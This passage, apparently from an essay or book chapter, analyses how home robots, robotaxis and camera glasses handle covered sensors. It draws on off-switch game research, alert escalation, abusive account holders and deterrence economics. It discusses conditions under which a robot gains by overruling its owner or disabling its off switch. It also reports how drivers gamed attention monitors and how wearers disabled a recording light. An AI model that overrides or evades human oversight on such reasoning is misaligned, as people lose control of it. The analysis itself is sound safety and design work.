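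Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that watching is worth +4 to its owner, perhaps because she is unsteady today and would welcome the help. There is a 40% chance that it is worth −6, because she is undressing. If the robot ignores the cover and watches anyway, the expected value is

0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0

Staying blind is also worth 0. If the robot asks, and she knows which situation she is in, she says yes when watching would help and no when it would hurt. The expected value is then

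0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4

The robot gains from asking a person because her answer contains information it lacks. She blocks bad actions and allows good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting for her answer is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad.

People make mistakes, however. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, asking is worth 2.4 × (1 − *e*) − 2.4 × *e*. That comes to 1.92 if she errs one time in ten, and to nothing if she errs half the time, when her answer is no better than a coin toss. The robot's own confidence matters too:

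| Chance that watching helps | Value of ignoring the cover | Value of asking a user who never errs | Error rate at which asking loses its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 2.4 | 50% |
| 75% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 33% |
| 90% | 3.0 | 3.6 | 14% |
| 100% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0% |

A robot that is certain it knows best gains nothing by asking its owner, and any chance that the owner will answer wrongly gives it a reason to overrule them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also points out that a robot that is too uncertain asks so often that it stops being useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves in a related model that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

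Robots have good reason to be uncertain about people's privacy preferences. In *Benchmarking LLM Privacy Recognition for Social Robot Decision Making*, Sullivan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 450 people and ten language models the same 50 household scenes and asked what a robot should do with the information it had collected. The models' choices generally didn't match the people's well. The models tended to choose the most protective options, but came closer to people's choices when the researchers showed them examples of people's answers. Newer models may guess better, but a robot that guessed as those models did would belong near the top of the table, where asking is worthwhile.

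Treating every user as unreliable would undo the argument. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch, but that this reasoning does not extend to an adult with a physical disability. A person with dementia falls somewhere between the two, and their judgement may be better in the morning than at night. It would be safer for the person and their family to agree on the robot's behaviour in advance than for the robot to estimate how often its owner is wrong.

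### Where the argument runs out

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and finds that a robot can sometimes do better by not asking, even when the person is perfectly rational.

In one example, an agent has code that will delete files for a user. Only the user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the agent knows which system the code is for. If the agent always asks before running the code, the user has to answer without knowing which type it is, and the average payoff is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent asks only about code for the new system, which could crash the computer. It runs code for the old system without asking, because at worst that code fails harmlessly.

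When an owner hangs a towel over her robot's camera, she knows why she did it, but the robot may have heard a crash in the kitchen that she didn't. Garber and colleagues show that the robot can always leave the decision to her if she knows everything it knows, or if it can tell her all of it. So it should report the crash first and then ask whether it may look. Telling her only part of what it knows is less dependable, because limited communication sometimes means that the robot's best strategy is to defer to her less.

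Peeking is another loophole. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that if the robot can learn what the person wants from some other source, it may do better to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide. For a covered camera, this would mean lifting the towel to find out whether the owner minds, which does the harm before the robot has an answer. A designer who uses this kind of calculation has to count the look itself as a harm, even if the robot deletes the picture a second later.

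The model also includes only the user's interests. Suppose that watching the bedroom is worth another 8 to the woman's frail husband, whatever it is worth to her. Ignoring the towel is now worth 0 + 8 = 8 to the couple, while asking her is worth 2.4 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.2, because she sometimes says no when he needs the help. Overruling her therefore scores higher, even though her answers are always right for herself. This doesn't yet justify pulling down the towel, because the husband may want privacy too, and the robot might be able to protect him while observing less, for example by listening for a call.

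Asking also requires someone who can answer. If the robot hears a crash and gets no reply, the chance that watching would help might rise to 95%. Looking would then be worth 3.5 on the same scale, while waiting for an answer that never comes is worth nothing. The owner can settle this beforehand by telling the robot it may look if it hears a fall and she stays silent for, say, 30 seconds. Without that permission, the robot can still call for someone who can go and see.

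## When should it alert someone, and whom?

If a robot hears a crash while its camera is covered and its owner doesn't answer it, it should call someone, but it has to decide whom. A neighbour could knock on the door within minutes, an ambulance crew could treat a broken hip, and the manufacturer's support staff could try to talk to the owner through the robot. Each of them would also learn something about her, perhaps including what she covered the camera to hide.

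### What each recipient learns

| Recipient | What the alert can achieve | What it discloses | What to agree first |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | They uncover the sensor or say why it should stay covered | Nothing, unless someone overhears | How the machine gets their attention |
| Others present | They check on the user or clear the lens | That someone wanted privacy | Whether the machine may speak in front of guests |
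| Operator | Staff talk to the user, stop the machine or arrange a repair | When and where the cover went on | When staff may call, look or listen |
| Employer | A manager repairs the camera or talks to the worker | The worker's habits, and possible misconduct | When a cover counts as misconduct |
| Family or carers | Someone visits, or explains that the user is away | The user's routines and visitors | Whom to call, in what order and at what hours |
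| Emergency services | A crew treats an injury or puts out a fire | The address and the suspected emergency | How the crew gets in |
| Police | Officers stop violence | A suspicion of crime, which may lead to a search | What evidence justifies the call |

Alerting the user has almost no downside, because the user is often the person who covered the sensor. It also lets them fix an accidental blockage, such as a forgotten shutter or a muddy lens. In an emergency such as a kitchen fire, consent matters less, because nobody expects a machine to check for it before alerting someone.

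Most of the difficult cases fall in between, where an alert can undo part of the privacy that the cover provides. If a robot messages a woman's son whenever she closes its shutter, he never sees her undressed, but he may notice that she closes it every Friday from nine until eleven. She may then leave it open on Fridays, or stop inviting the visitor she closes it for. A message that reads "no reply since 9.10" would bring him to her home just as quickly without mentioning the shutter.

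### The only witness

The reason to alert someone is that there may be an emergency nobody else can see. In December 2025 a woman gave birth in a Waymo robotaxi on the way to a San Francisco hospital. Fortune (2025) reports that Waymo's support team detected "unusual activity" in the car, called to check on her and alerted 911. In an ordinary taxi, the driver would have noticed. If the support team relied on the cabin camera, a coat over the lens could have delayed its response.

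A woman in labour can usually ask for help herself, so the camera matters more for a passenger who has lost consciousness. According to the passenger safety plan in Waymo's *Advice Letter 0003* (2025), a filing with California's transport regulator, support staff contact 911 if they observe a medical event that needs it. They can't see one if a coat is covering the camera. Under the privacy policy it updated in August, Waymo (2026) records video throughout a trip but sound only during calls with support staff or when riders turn on the microphones. Calling the car is therefore useful even if the passenger doesn't reply, because staff may hear an argument or laboured breathing.

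Even when the camera is uncovered, nobody may be watching on most trips. *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo* (Ding, 2026) quotes Waymo's support page, which says that staff "occasionally" view live video in urgent circumstances. Recordings help only afterwards, if they still exist. Carscoops' *A Thief’s Getaway Waymo Had 29 Cameras Watching* describes a burglar who escaped from a San Francisco yoga studio by robotaxi. Waymo had deleted the cabin footage by the time the police served a search warrant. On an ordinary ride, covering the lens therefore usually removes the chance that someone will look, which is a smaller loss than blocking the view of someone who is already watching.

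### What robotaxi companies tell riders

Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) has the plainest rule, "Do not block or obscure the cabin camera", and explains that the camera helps track who is in the car. The guide warns that the car may pull over or cancel the ride if riders misuse their seat belts, but gives no such warning about the camera. Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Rules* forbid anything that could interfere with the car's proper operation and let the company suspend riders who break them.

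Tesla also gives riders less reason to cover the lens. According to its *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice*, the cabin camera stays off until the car needs it, for example to check occupancy, answer a support request or help in an emergency. A green symbol on the touchscreen shows when the camera is active, though riders have to trust that the symbol is accurate. For riders in the invitation-only early access programme, Tesla collects cabin camera data by default.

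Waymo's rules are harder to interpret. Its terms of service (Waymo, October 2023) ban tampering with equipment in or on the car, including cameras. A rider who unscrews a camera has clearly broken that rule, but one who hangs a scarf in front of it could argue that they haven't. Waymo's simpler rider rules prohibit touching the cameras on the outside of the car but don't mention covering the ones inside.

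The safety plan makes the same distinction. If someone manipulates an external sensor, the car makes a safe stop, or stays where it is, and alerts support staff. They may end the trip, take action against the rider's account or report the rider to the police. This is a reasonable response to interference with sensors the car needs for driving. It would be excessive for interference with a cabin camera, and the plan doesn't apply it there.

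Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, is more open about monitoring riders. Its *Rider Manual* (2025) says that the camera inside the vehicle records at all times and that staff monitor riders through live sound and video "as needed". The manual's instructions for the ride include no rule about covering the lens. The emergency button above the seats calls Zoox, not 911, so the rider depends on Zoox's staff to pass the call on.

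In these documents, none of the three companies tells riders what will happen if they cover the cabin camera. A rider who wants to change a shirt can't predict whether the car will show a message, connect them to support or end the ride. A sentence on the touchscreen at the start of the trip would tell them.

Riders also have little control over when a company goes to the police. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* says officers who want the company's camera recordings need legal documents such as a warrant or subpoena. But Tesla's privacy notice lets the company share information at its discretion to respond to an emergency or protect public safety, and Waymo's policy has a similar exception. When a company contacts the police first, no judge has weighed its reasons, so the decision depends largely on how much evidence its staff require.

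### San Mateo, July 2026

On 6 July 2026, Waymo disabled a robotaxi in San Mateo, California, and called the police on the two 15-year-old boys inside. According to KTVU's *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns* (2026), a Waymo representative told officers that the internal camera showed passengers who looked drunk and seemed to be firing a gun out of the window. The representative described a black firearm that recoiled, and said the boys were passing it back and forth and hiding it from passers-by.

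Waymo sent the car to a shopping centre car park and told the boys it had a fault. About half a dozen officers ordered them out and searched the car. They found an open container of alcohol and a toy gun that fires soft, water-filled beads. Ding reports that a bystander's photographs showed the boys hanging out of the windows, and that the police said the boys could have left the car at any time. The officers handed the boys over to their parents without arresting them.

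None of these reports mentions a covered camera. Waymo acted on what the boys were doing, which it learned through a working camera. The case therefore can't show how Waymo would respond to a blinded camera, but it shows what can follow once an operator calls the police.

The decision to call the police is easy to defend. A passenger appeared to be firing a gun from a moving car, which would endanger everyone on the street, and asking for an explanation first would have given a real gunman more time. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) quotes a police spokesperson who called the detention "wholly appropriate". She said officers made a "high-risk traffic stop" because they had received a call about a firearm being shot from a moving vehicle whose occupants might be drunk.

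Waymo's staff had a view of the cabin and still took a toy for a gun. The word "firearm" then shaped how the officers approached the car, and the stop could have ended badly if one of the boys had raised the toy. Staff who face a covered lens know much less. If they report a possible crime anyway, they may send armed officers to someone changing a shirt. They should tell the police only what they know, for instance that the camera is covered, that the rider hasn't answered two calls and that nothing else suggests violence.

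The story about a fault may have kept the boys calm and in one place, which was safer than a chase. But it gives riders who read about it less reason to believe the next message from a robotaxi, including one that asks them to uncover the camera because a passenger might need help.

Experts Neuman interviewed disagreed about how much privacy a robotaxi passenger should expect. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, said that being in a car without another person "makes you think it's private". Alessandro Acquisti of MIT doubted that riders get enough information about the monitoring to give informed consent. The security specialist Bruce Schneier compared the cabin camera to a taxi driver's glance in the rear-view mirror and thought some supervision made sense. His comparison is a good one, but it also supports restraint when the camera's view is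 blocked, because a taxi driver who finds a coat hanging in front of the mirror asks the passenger to move it.

The size of these services is also a practical reason for restraint. In a January 2026 filing, Waymo reported more than 450,000 paid driverless trips a week. If riders covered the camera on 1% of them, the rate assumed in the earlier robotaxi example, it would happen 4,500 times a week. Calling the police each time would overwhelm them with reports about innocent passengers. If support staff called each rider for five minutes instead, the calls would take 375 hours a week, or the working time of nine or ten people.

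### Alerts to an employer

When a delivery or truck driver's camera is covered, the alert often goes to a manager. Verizon Connect's help page for fleet managers lists a covered driver camera under driving behaviour, even though dirt can also block the lens. A manager who sees it listed with speeding and phone use may assume it is another offence.

An employer has an interest in knowing that a truck's camera is covered, because the company is responsible for the truck and can replace a broken camera, and because a distracted driver endangers other people on the road. If the system alerts only the driver, a driver who taped over the lens to use a phone can ignore the message.

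Drivers still have reasons to object. Long-distance truckers may eat, change and sleep in the cab, so a record of when they cover the lens is partly a record of their private lives. A manager learns nothing about road safety from an alert sent at two in the morning from a parked truck. Drivers may also fear that the company will use a safety device to build a disciplinary case, and someone who needs the job can't easily refuse the camera.

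A company can use the same data to warn drivers and to assess them. According to a privacy notice for drivers issued in Amazon's name, the company uses personal information to give real-time warnings in the vehicle when it detects unsafe conditions or behaviour. The notice also lists assessing whether drivers and the transport companies they work for comply with Amazon's policies, so a driver may have to satisfy both Amazon and the transport company. The notice doesn't mention covered cameras, but it shows why a driver might see a safety warning as the first step towards a complaint.

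A fleet could meet most of these objections by linking the alert to movement. The camera would first warn the driver that its lens is covered. It would notify the manager only if the truck travelled for about ten minutes with the lens still covered, and it would record nothing about covers while the truck was parked and the driver was off duty. Managers and drivers should agree on those limits before the fleet installs the cameras, along with a rule that nobody faces discipline over a single alert without a chance to explain it. A driver could still use a phone for nine minutes without the manager being notified, so the warning in the cab should start straight away.

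### Alerts from a care robot

At home, a missed alert can leave someone lying on the floor for a long time after a fall. A person who can't get up may become cold and dehydrated and develop pressure sores, even if the fall broke no bones. The harm grows with time, so an alert helps most when the person lives alone and expects no visitor until morning.

People who want help in an emergency don't necessarily want their helpers to watch them. In the birthday-party experiment, some participants hid from a caregiver they had named themselves. They were keeping a secret from that person, but the result still suggests that naming someone as a caregiver doesn't mean giving them permission to look.

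An alert should prompt someone to call or visit without opening a live view of the bedroom. If the owner has agreed to a silhouette from a depth camera, the robot could send that as well. But it shouldn't start using the silhouette for the first time after she has covered the ordinary lens.

The household can also rely less on the robot's alert. A pendant with an emergency button works even when the camera is covered, although someone who is unconscious can't press it. A daily phone call from a friend limits how long a fall can go unnoticed. With arrangements like these, the owner still has some protection when she closes the shutter for an hour.

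### Asking before calling

A graded alert starts with the person who loses least by receiving it. It goes further only if nobody responds or if new evidence of danger appears. For a home robot, the steps could be:

1. When the camera goes dark, the robot tells the owner what it can no longer do and asks how long she wants privacy.
2. When that time is up, it asks whether she is all right. If she doesn't answer, it asks again a few minutes later, more loudly.
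3. If she is still silent, it phones a person she has chosen.
4. It calls emergency services only if something besides the cover and the silence points to danger, such as a cry for help, a smoke alarm or the sound of a fall.

Some invented figures help explain the order. Suppose owners cover their robots' cameras 10,000 times, and 20 of those times the owner falls and can't get up. When the robot asks, 12 of the 20 call out for help and get it. The other eight can't speak. Of the owners who are fine, 95% answer the first question, and 80% of the rest answer the second. The robot heard a crash when six of those eight fell, and 1% of the owners who are fine but silent had dropped something that made a similar noise.

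| What the robot knows | Owners who are fine | Owners who have fallen | Share who need help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera is covered | 9,980 | 20 | 0.2% |
| No answer to the first question | 499 | 8 | 1.6% |
| No answer to either question | 100 | 8 | 7.4% |
| No answer to either question, after a crash | 1 | 6 | 86% |

Whether an alert is worthwhile depends on that share, *p*, and on what is at stake. If *b* is the benefit of sending help to someone who needs it and *c* is the cost of sending it to someone who doesn't, the robot should send the alert when *p* is greater than

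*c* / (*b* + *c*)

Suppose a neighbour's wasted trip does 1 unit of harm, and her finding a fallen owner tonight instead of tomorrow does 50 units of good. Calling her makes sense once *p* passes 1/51, or about 2%, which happens after the second question but not after the first. Suppose also that an ambulance would do a further 20 units of good if the owner has fallen, but a further 20 units of harm if she is fine, because the crew might break down her door and couldn't attend another patient in the meantime. Calling it then makes sense only once *p* passes 50%. With silence alone, *p* is far below that, but it is well above 50% when the silence follows a crash.

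An owner who covered the camera three times a day would take about nine years to reach 10,000 covers. With only one question, her neighbour would get a call about once a week, nearly always for nothing, and might soon stop coming. The second question reduces the calls to about one a month.

When someone has no neighbour to name, the ambulance would provide the whole benefit of 70, which lowers the threshold for calling it to 20/90, or 22%. Silence without a crash still doesn't reach that threshold, so the two owners who fell quietly would get no help under this rule. A paid alarm service that sends its own staff could cover such cases, since a wasted visit from them does less harm than a wasted ambulance trip.

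The owner should know before she agrees to a waiting period that it can delay help. If she asks for 20 minutes and slips in the first minute, she lies on the floor for another 19 before the robot asks its first question. She can shorten the delay by letting the robot ask as soon as it hears a crash. If it hears a cry for help, it should skip the remaining steps.

In a robotaxi, the same steps have to fit into a short ride. The car can show a message asking the rider to clear the lens, then support staff can call. Waymo's staff already contact riders who don't buckle their seat belts, so they could do the same about a covered camera. Silence is weak evidence of an emergency because people fall asleep in taxis. InsideEVs' *‘They Stopped the Music’* describes a video in which a police officer knocks several times on the door of a Waymo before opening it to check on a rider slumped with his eyes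 closed. If the rider doesn't answer, an operator could first stop the car somewhere safe, phone the rider's own number and send its roadside staff. Staff should call 911 at once if they hear a struggle during the call or the rider says they can't breathe. Under safety ratings for assisted driving, a car is likewise expected to call for help after its driver has ignored repeated warnings.

Adult robotaxi passengers could also choose a contact in advance, such as a friend they name in the app. Waymo already does something like this with its teen accounts, which are available in some areas. The company may tell the linked parent or guardian about incidents during a trip. Both the app and the home robot should let people change their contact privately, since they may be afraid of the person who receives the alerts.

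## How could bad actors exploit each response?

Suppose a home robot messages a woman's husband whenever she covers its camera. The message may protect her if he is kind, but it may put her in danger if he is violent, and the robot's software can't distinguish the two cases. Thieves, protesters and people who just want to look at their phones can also exploit the other responses.

### Hiding from a machine that carries on

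A wrongdoer risks nothing by covering a machine's sensor if the machine carries on and doesn't report it. A dishonest carer could hang a towel over a home robot's camera, search the owner's drawers and take the towel down again. The robot would keep vacuuming, and the owner would never learn that the camera had been covered. A notice on the owner's screen that the lens was covered from 2.10 to 2.25 would remove much of the carer's advantage.

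People can also leave a sensor uncovered and learn what will pass its checks. AAA's *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022) describes ten-minute motorway tests in which researchers from the American motoring organisation tried to trick the driver monitoring in four cars. The cars with driver-facing cameras allowed more than two minutes of simulated inattention on average, and those that relied on the steering wheel allowed more than five. The cars dated from 2020 and 2021, so newer ones may do better.

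Ordinary drivers learn similar habits without setting out to cheat. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports on 14 people who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month, having never used Autopilot or a similar system. At the time, Autopilot judged attention only by force on the steering wheel. If a driver didn't respond to a reminder, the warnings escalated until the car slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

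The drivers covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. About half the time, they had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently weren't moving it enough. From the first week to the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26% and the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%.

The drivers learned how quickly they needed to respond to the reminders. Around the time of each one, they looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel more often than before. Judged only by the escalated warnings, they would seem to have become more attentive. The lockout didn't work on everyone, since one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. With only 14 drivers, the study can't show how common each habit is, and IIHS says the effect on safety is hard to measure.

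A simple time limit on covered cameras would fail for the same reason. If a robotaxi reacted only after a minute, some passengers would soon learn that they could cover its cameras for just under a minute without a response.

### A light that protects bystanders

With smart glasses, unlike in the usual case, the person who wants to avoid notice is the one with the camera. Meta's camera glasses have a small light that shows bystanders when the wearer is recording. A wearer who wants to film in secret has to hide the light, so Meta responds by refusing to let the camera record if the light is covered.

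Some wearers found ways around this. 404 Media's *A $60 Mod to Meta’s Ray-Bans Disables Its Privacy-Protecting Recording Light* described a hobbyist who disabled the light for paying customers around the United States. Techwalla's *Ray-Ban Meta Recording Light Removal* reports that IPVM, a surveillance industry publication, tested Meta's May 2026 software and found that tampered glasses still recorded. In July, Meta announced an update that shuts off the camera if the glasses detect damage to the light, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*. The company also removed marketplace listings offering to disable the light.

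The glasses still checked the light only when a recording began, so in August Meta extended the check to the whole recording, according to *Meta Closes the Ray-Ban Glasses Trick for Hiding the Recording Light* (Edwards, 2026). A car that checks its cabin camera only when assisted driving starts has the same weakness the glasses had before August.

Each fix also makes the glasses slightly more likely to fail an honest wearer. Edwards notes that Meta hasn't said how sensitive the new check is, so a stray thumb or a strand of hair might end a video the wearer wanted. The fixes benefit bystanders, but only those who notice the light and know what it means. Some bystanders have a lot to lose. Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, reports that abusers have used smart glasses to record survivors secretly.

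Bystanders depend on the manufacturer as well as the wearer to keep the recording light working. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a *Financial Times* report that Meta is testing glasses that would take photographs every few seconds, and that executives have discussed leaving the light off during this. Lawmakers could restrict tampering, but that alone wouldn't stop a company from changing its own design. PPC Land's *Meta blocks camera on AI glasses if LED light is destroyed* describes an American state bill that would make it a crime to disable the recording light on a wearable device used in a place of business.

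### Stopping somebody else's machine

Refusal lets outsiders stop a machine they don't own. In the summer of 2023, an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless Waymo and Cruise cars in San Francisco. Each car stayed where it was until someone removed the cone. Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023) counts dozens of these incidents over a few months. Mission Local (2023) followed four members on a Saturday night in July as they reached three cars within about 70 minutes of meeting.

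The protesters objected to companies testing the cars on public streets with little say from residents. One organiser told reporters that the cone was "a funny image that could captivate people", according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*. The protesters also complained about safety. KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* (2023) reports that the city's fire department had logged more than 60 incidents involving driverless cars since May 2022. Some cars had got in the way of emergency crews, but a car stopped by a cone can also block a fire engine.

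A traffic cone placed on the bonnet can stop a robotaxi, whether it hides part of the road from the sensors or the software treats it as an obstacle. An ordinary taxi driver could get out and remove the cone, but a robotaxi company has to send someone, so a prank that takes seconds can put a car out of service for much longer. The company can't have its cars ignore objects on the bonnet, because one of them might be a person. It can make the stop easier to undo, for example by letting remote staff move the car slowly to the kerb once they have confirmed the way is clear.

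The danger is greater when someone is inside the vehicle. A stalker could cover a robotaxi's sensors to stop it and reach the passenger, so the car should keep its doors locked from the outside and connect the passenger to support staff at once. A care robot that refuses to lift its user without a working camera creates a similar danger at home, because a cruel relative could tape over the camera and keep the user in bed all day.

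### When the abuser runs the account

Security engineers usually try to keep strangers out of a system. But in an abusive relationship, the attacker may be the person who set up the devices and controls the account, as Hutchings points out in *Technology facilitated abuse and the security paradox*. Software can't detect whether the account holder is abusive from how they use it. For example, tracking a child to make sure they reach school safely looks technically the same as tracking a partner to spy on them.

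The problem is common enough to matter to designers of household robots. Refuge's specialist team for technology-facilitated and economic abuse received 967 referrals in the year to March 2026, up from 542 the year before, according to *Refuge data reveals 78% rise in tech and economic abuse referrals* in Today's Family Lawyer. Those figures cover more than smart devices, and part of the increase may come from more people knowing where to seek help.

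For *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail*, Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023) interviewed three survivors of partner abuse and 17 people who support survivors, and collected 39 cases involving connected devices such as cameras, thermostats and locks. One abuser disconnected a partner's devices to stop them from seeking help. Another changed the code on a smart lock to shut the partner out. Most of the accounts are second-hand and come from the American Midwest, so they show what abusers do but not how often they do it.

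Graceful degradation could make this kind of isolation harder to spot. Suppose an abuser closes the shutter on a robot that would otherwise call for help if it saw someone lying injured. The robot loses only the function the victim needs and still plays music and carries the laundry, so a visitor notices nothing wrong.

Closing a shutter takes no expertise, and other misuse often takes little. Turk and Hutchings (2025), in *Spy-oT*, gave 25 people household devices and asked them to find ways someone could abuse the devices. Participants mostly found misuses by trying the apps and handling the devices, and seldom began with a plan. Most of the technical attacks they suggested would not have worked. A robot's designers should therefore worry less about hackers than about what a jealous partner could do through its ordinary menu.

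Alerts create the opposite danger, because they reveal to the abuser what the victim has done. About half of the people Stephenson and colleagues interviewed said an abuser might notice if a survivor changed a device. Some abusers retaliate, so many survivors leave the devices alone and live with the surveillance. One survivor turned off the home alarm's notifications when leaving, which made the escape harder for the partner to notice. An alarm system that alerted the account holder whenever someone turned off notifications would have given the survivor away.

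An attacker can also set off false alerts until nobody responds. In the earlier example of a neighbour who checks on a robot's owner, eight of 108 calls over about nine years were real emergencies, and a visit was worthwhile if at least one call in 51 was real. Just over 300 extra false calls would push the share below that level. An abuser could do this by causing one every 11 days over the same period, and it would then be sensible for the neighbour to stop coming.

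### When a covered lens looks like a confession

Covering a sensor becomes more suspicious when fewer people with nothing to hide do it. In the earlier robotaxi example, when the share of passengers who covered the camera for innocent reasons fell from 1% to 0.01%, the share of those covering it who intended harm rose from 0.5% to 33%. Economists have a theory of how such a fall can lead to further falls.

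Peppet (2011), in *Unraveling Privacy*, uses an example from the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart to explain how silence can stop protecting people who withhold information. A buyer can't open a crate of oranges before paying but knows that it holds at most 100. The seller may stay silent but faces stiff penalties for lying, and the buyer can count the oranges after delivery. A seller with 100 oranges will say so, because a silent seller gets a lower price. The buyer then knows that a silent seller has at most 99, so a seller with 99 speaks up too. The same reasoning applies all the way down to a seller with one orange, so silence no longer protects any seller.

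Peppet gives the example of drivers who let an insurer monitor them in return for a discount. If careful drivers accept the monitor, the insurer may assume that anyone who refuses is a bad driver. A robotaxi company could start the same process with its cabin camera.

Suppose passengers cause between $0 and $10 of expected damage per ride, spread evenly across that range. The company charges passengers who leave the camera uncovered for their own expected damage, and charges each passenger who covers it the average for everyone who does. At first everyone covers the lens and pays $5. Passengers whose expected damage is below $5 save money by uncovering it, which raises the average for the rest to $7.50. Those below $7.50 then uncover it too, and this continues until only the passengers who cause the most damage still cover the lens and pay nearly $10.

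Assuming the worst about someone who withholds information works only under strict conditions. Peppet cites the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, who showed in 1986 that a buyer should assume the worst about a silent seller if the buyer knows what information to ask for and which way the seller wants to sway the decision. The seller must also be able to reveal the information easily, and the buyer must be able to check it.

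Real cases often break one of these conditions:

- A person may be unable to prove ignorance. A driver who didn't know that the sun visor was blocking the lens looks the same as one who put it there on purpose.
- The other side may not know how bad to assume things are. Before American law required nutrition labels, makers of low-fat salad dressings printed the fat content and makers of fattier ones didn't. Shoppers couldn't tell a fairly fatty dressing from a very fatty one.
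- People may share a norm against disclosure. At colleges that made reporting SAT scores voluntary, women and African American applicants were more likely to withhold even reasonably good scores. The researchers suggested that many saw the test as unfair.

The theory fails most clearly when honest people value privacy for itself. Suppose every passenger in the robotaxi example would pay *v* dollars to keep the lens covered. They then uncover it only if doing so saves them more than *v*, so the process stops once the passengers causing less than 10 − 2*v* dollars of damage have uncovered it. If *v* is $3, passengers who cause more than $4 of damage still cover the lens. If *v* is $5 or more, nobody has a reason to uncover it.

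Some passengers care much more about privacy than others. If half of the passengers at every level of damage always cover the lens, and the other half don't mind the camera, the price for covering settles at about $5.86. Careful passengers who want privacy then pay for damage they didn't cause, while the passengers who do the most damage can cover the lens and pay less than they should.

Peppet doubts that such limits will preserve much privacy, because companies such as insurers are good at drawing conclusions when people withhold information. His worry is reasonable where the discount for sharing it is large. Passengers who are short of money also face more pressure, since they will give up privacy for a smaller saving.

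A law that only stops the company from asking passengers to leave the lens uncovered wouldn't help, because careful passengers would do so unasked. A rule against using information about whether the lens was covered works better, because the company then couldn't raise a fare or lower a passenger's rating over a covered lens.

An abusive partner can still ask "What are you hiding?" when someone closes a home robot's shutter. A default schedule can help. If the robot closes its own shutter every night from ten until seven, a closed shutter at midnight doesn't reveal who wanted it closed.

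### What deterrence costs honest users

A company could let people cover a camera and check some of them later. For a robotaxi, that might mean inspecting the seats after some of the rides on which the lens was covered. Let *g* be what a passenger gains from misuse, *f* the penalty if the company finds out, and *p* the chance of a check. If a check always exposes misuse, then misuse doesn't pay when

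*p* × *f* > *g*

If the gain is 20 and the penalty is 400, *p* must exceed 20/400, or 5%. If checks expose only half of the misuse, *p* must exceed 10%.

Most of the people checked will be innocent. Suppose passengers cover the lens on 10,000 rides, 100 of them to hide misuse, and the company checks 6% of those rides. Assume again that checks never miss misuse.

| Burden on innocent passengers | Calculation | Cost |
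|---|---|---|
| Delay and embarrassment | 594 checks at 2 each | 1,188 |
| Wrongful penalties | 1% of 594 checks, at 400 each | 2,376 |
| Total | | 3,564 |

If the checks deter all 100 misusers, they do more good than harm only if the harm to other people from each misuse would have exceeded about 36. Checks would be easy to justify if they prevented assaults, but hard to justify if they only prevented crumbs on the seats.

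If the company doubles the penalty to 800, it can halve the checks to 3% and deter people just as strongly. But about three innocent passengers would then pay 800 each instead of about six paying 400 each, so wrongful penalties would still total 2,376. The company can lower that total only by making fewer mistakes.

Inspecting the seats is less intrusive than demanding an explanation, because it reveals little about what the passenger did while the sensor was covered.

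Deterrence also assumes that people weigh the odds, which the driver with 12 lockouts apparently didn't do. It fails completely if the person who covers the sensor controls the checks. For example, an abuser who runs the household account would receive the report of his own misuse.

### Limits on who may cover what

Some defences work whatever the person's motive, because they limit what a cover can do to other people.

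| Sensor | Who may blind it | What must keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Home robot's bedroom camera | Anyone using the room | Every resident's way to call for help |
| Robotaxi's cabin camera | A passenger riding alone | The passenger's line to support staff |
| Robotaxi's road sensors | Maintenance staff, with the car parked | The car's ability to stop safely |
| Software agent's log | The user, for tasks that affect only them | Records of actions that affect others |

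A company can't physically stop a stranger from covering a lidar, but it can minimize the power the stranger gains by doing so. For a care robot, keeping a human carer on call serves the same purpose.

At home, software has to establish who counts as a resident. Stephenson and colleagues propose that anyone living in a home should be able to control the devices that watch or control it, and that people who move out should lose that ability. They allow for exceptions such as children and guests. The rule would have helped one survivor in their study, who asked Amazon to unlink a former partner's account from the doorbell. Amazon said this was impossible without the partner's password.

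An abuser who still lives in the home would pass the same test. The victim therefore needs a way to call for help that the abuser can't switch off from the account, such as a button that dials a number the victim chose in private. The abuser could still take the button away, so this only reduces the danger.

Stephenson and colleagues also want devices to keep a log that users can't delete, so that survivors can prove who watched a camera or changed a thermostat. They warn that an abuser could use the log to spy, as some already do with the records from alarms and garage doors. The log can protect the person in front of the lens by listing who viewed the camera's pictures, but it exposes them if it also lists who covered the lens. A shared robot could show everyone in the home who viewed the pictures and keep no lasting record of who covered the lens. Someone who lives alone and worries about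 a dishonest carer could choose to keep both records.

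## How can the behaviour be specified?

"Every resident must be able to call for help, whoever covers the camera" is a good principle, but an engineer can't build it without knowing how soon the call should go out, which sensors the robot may use to decide whether to call, and what happens if the robot is holding someone at the time. Designers find most of these details by working out what can go wrong.

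### Listing what can go wrong

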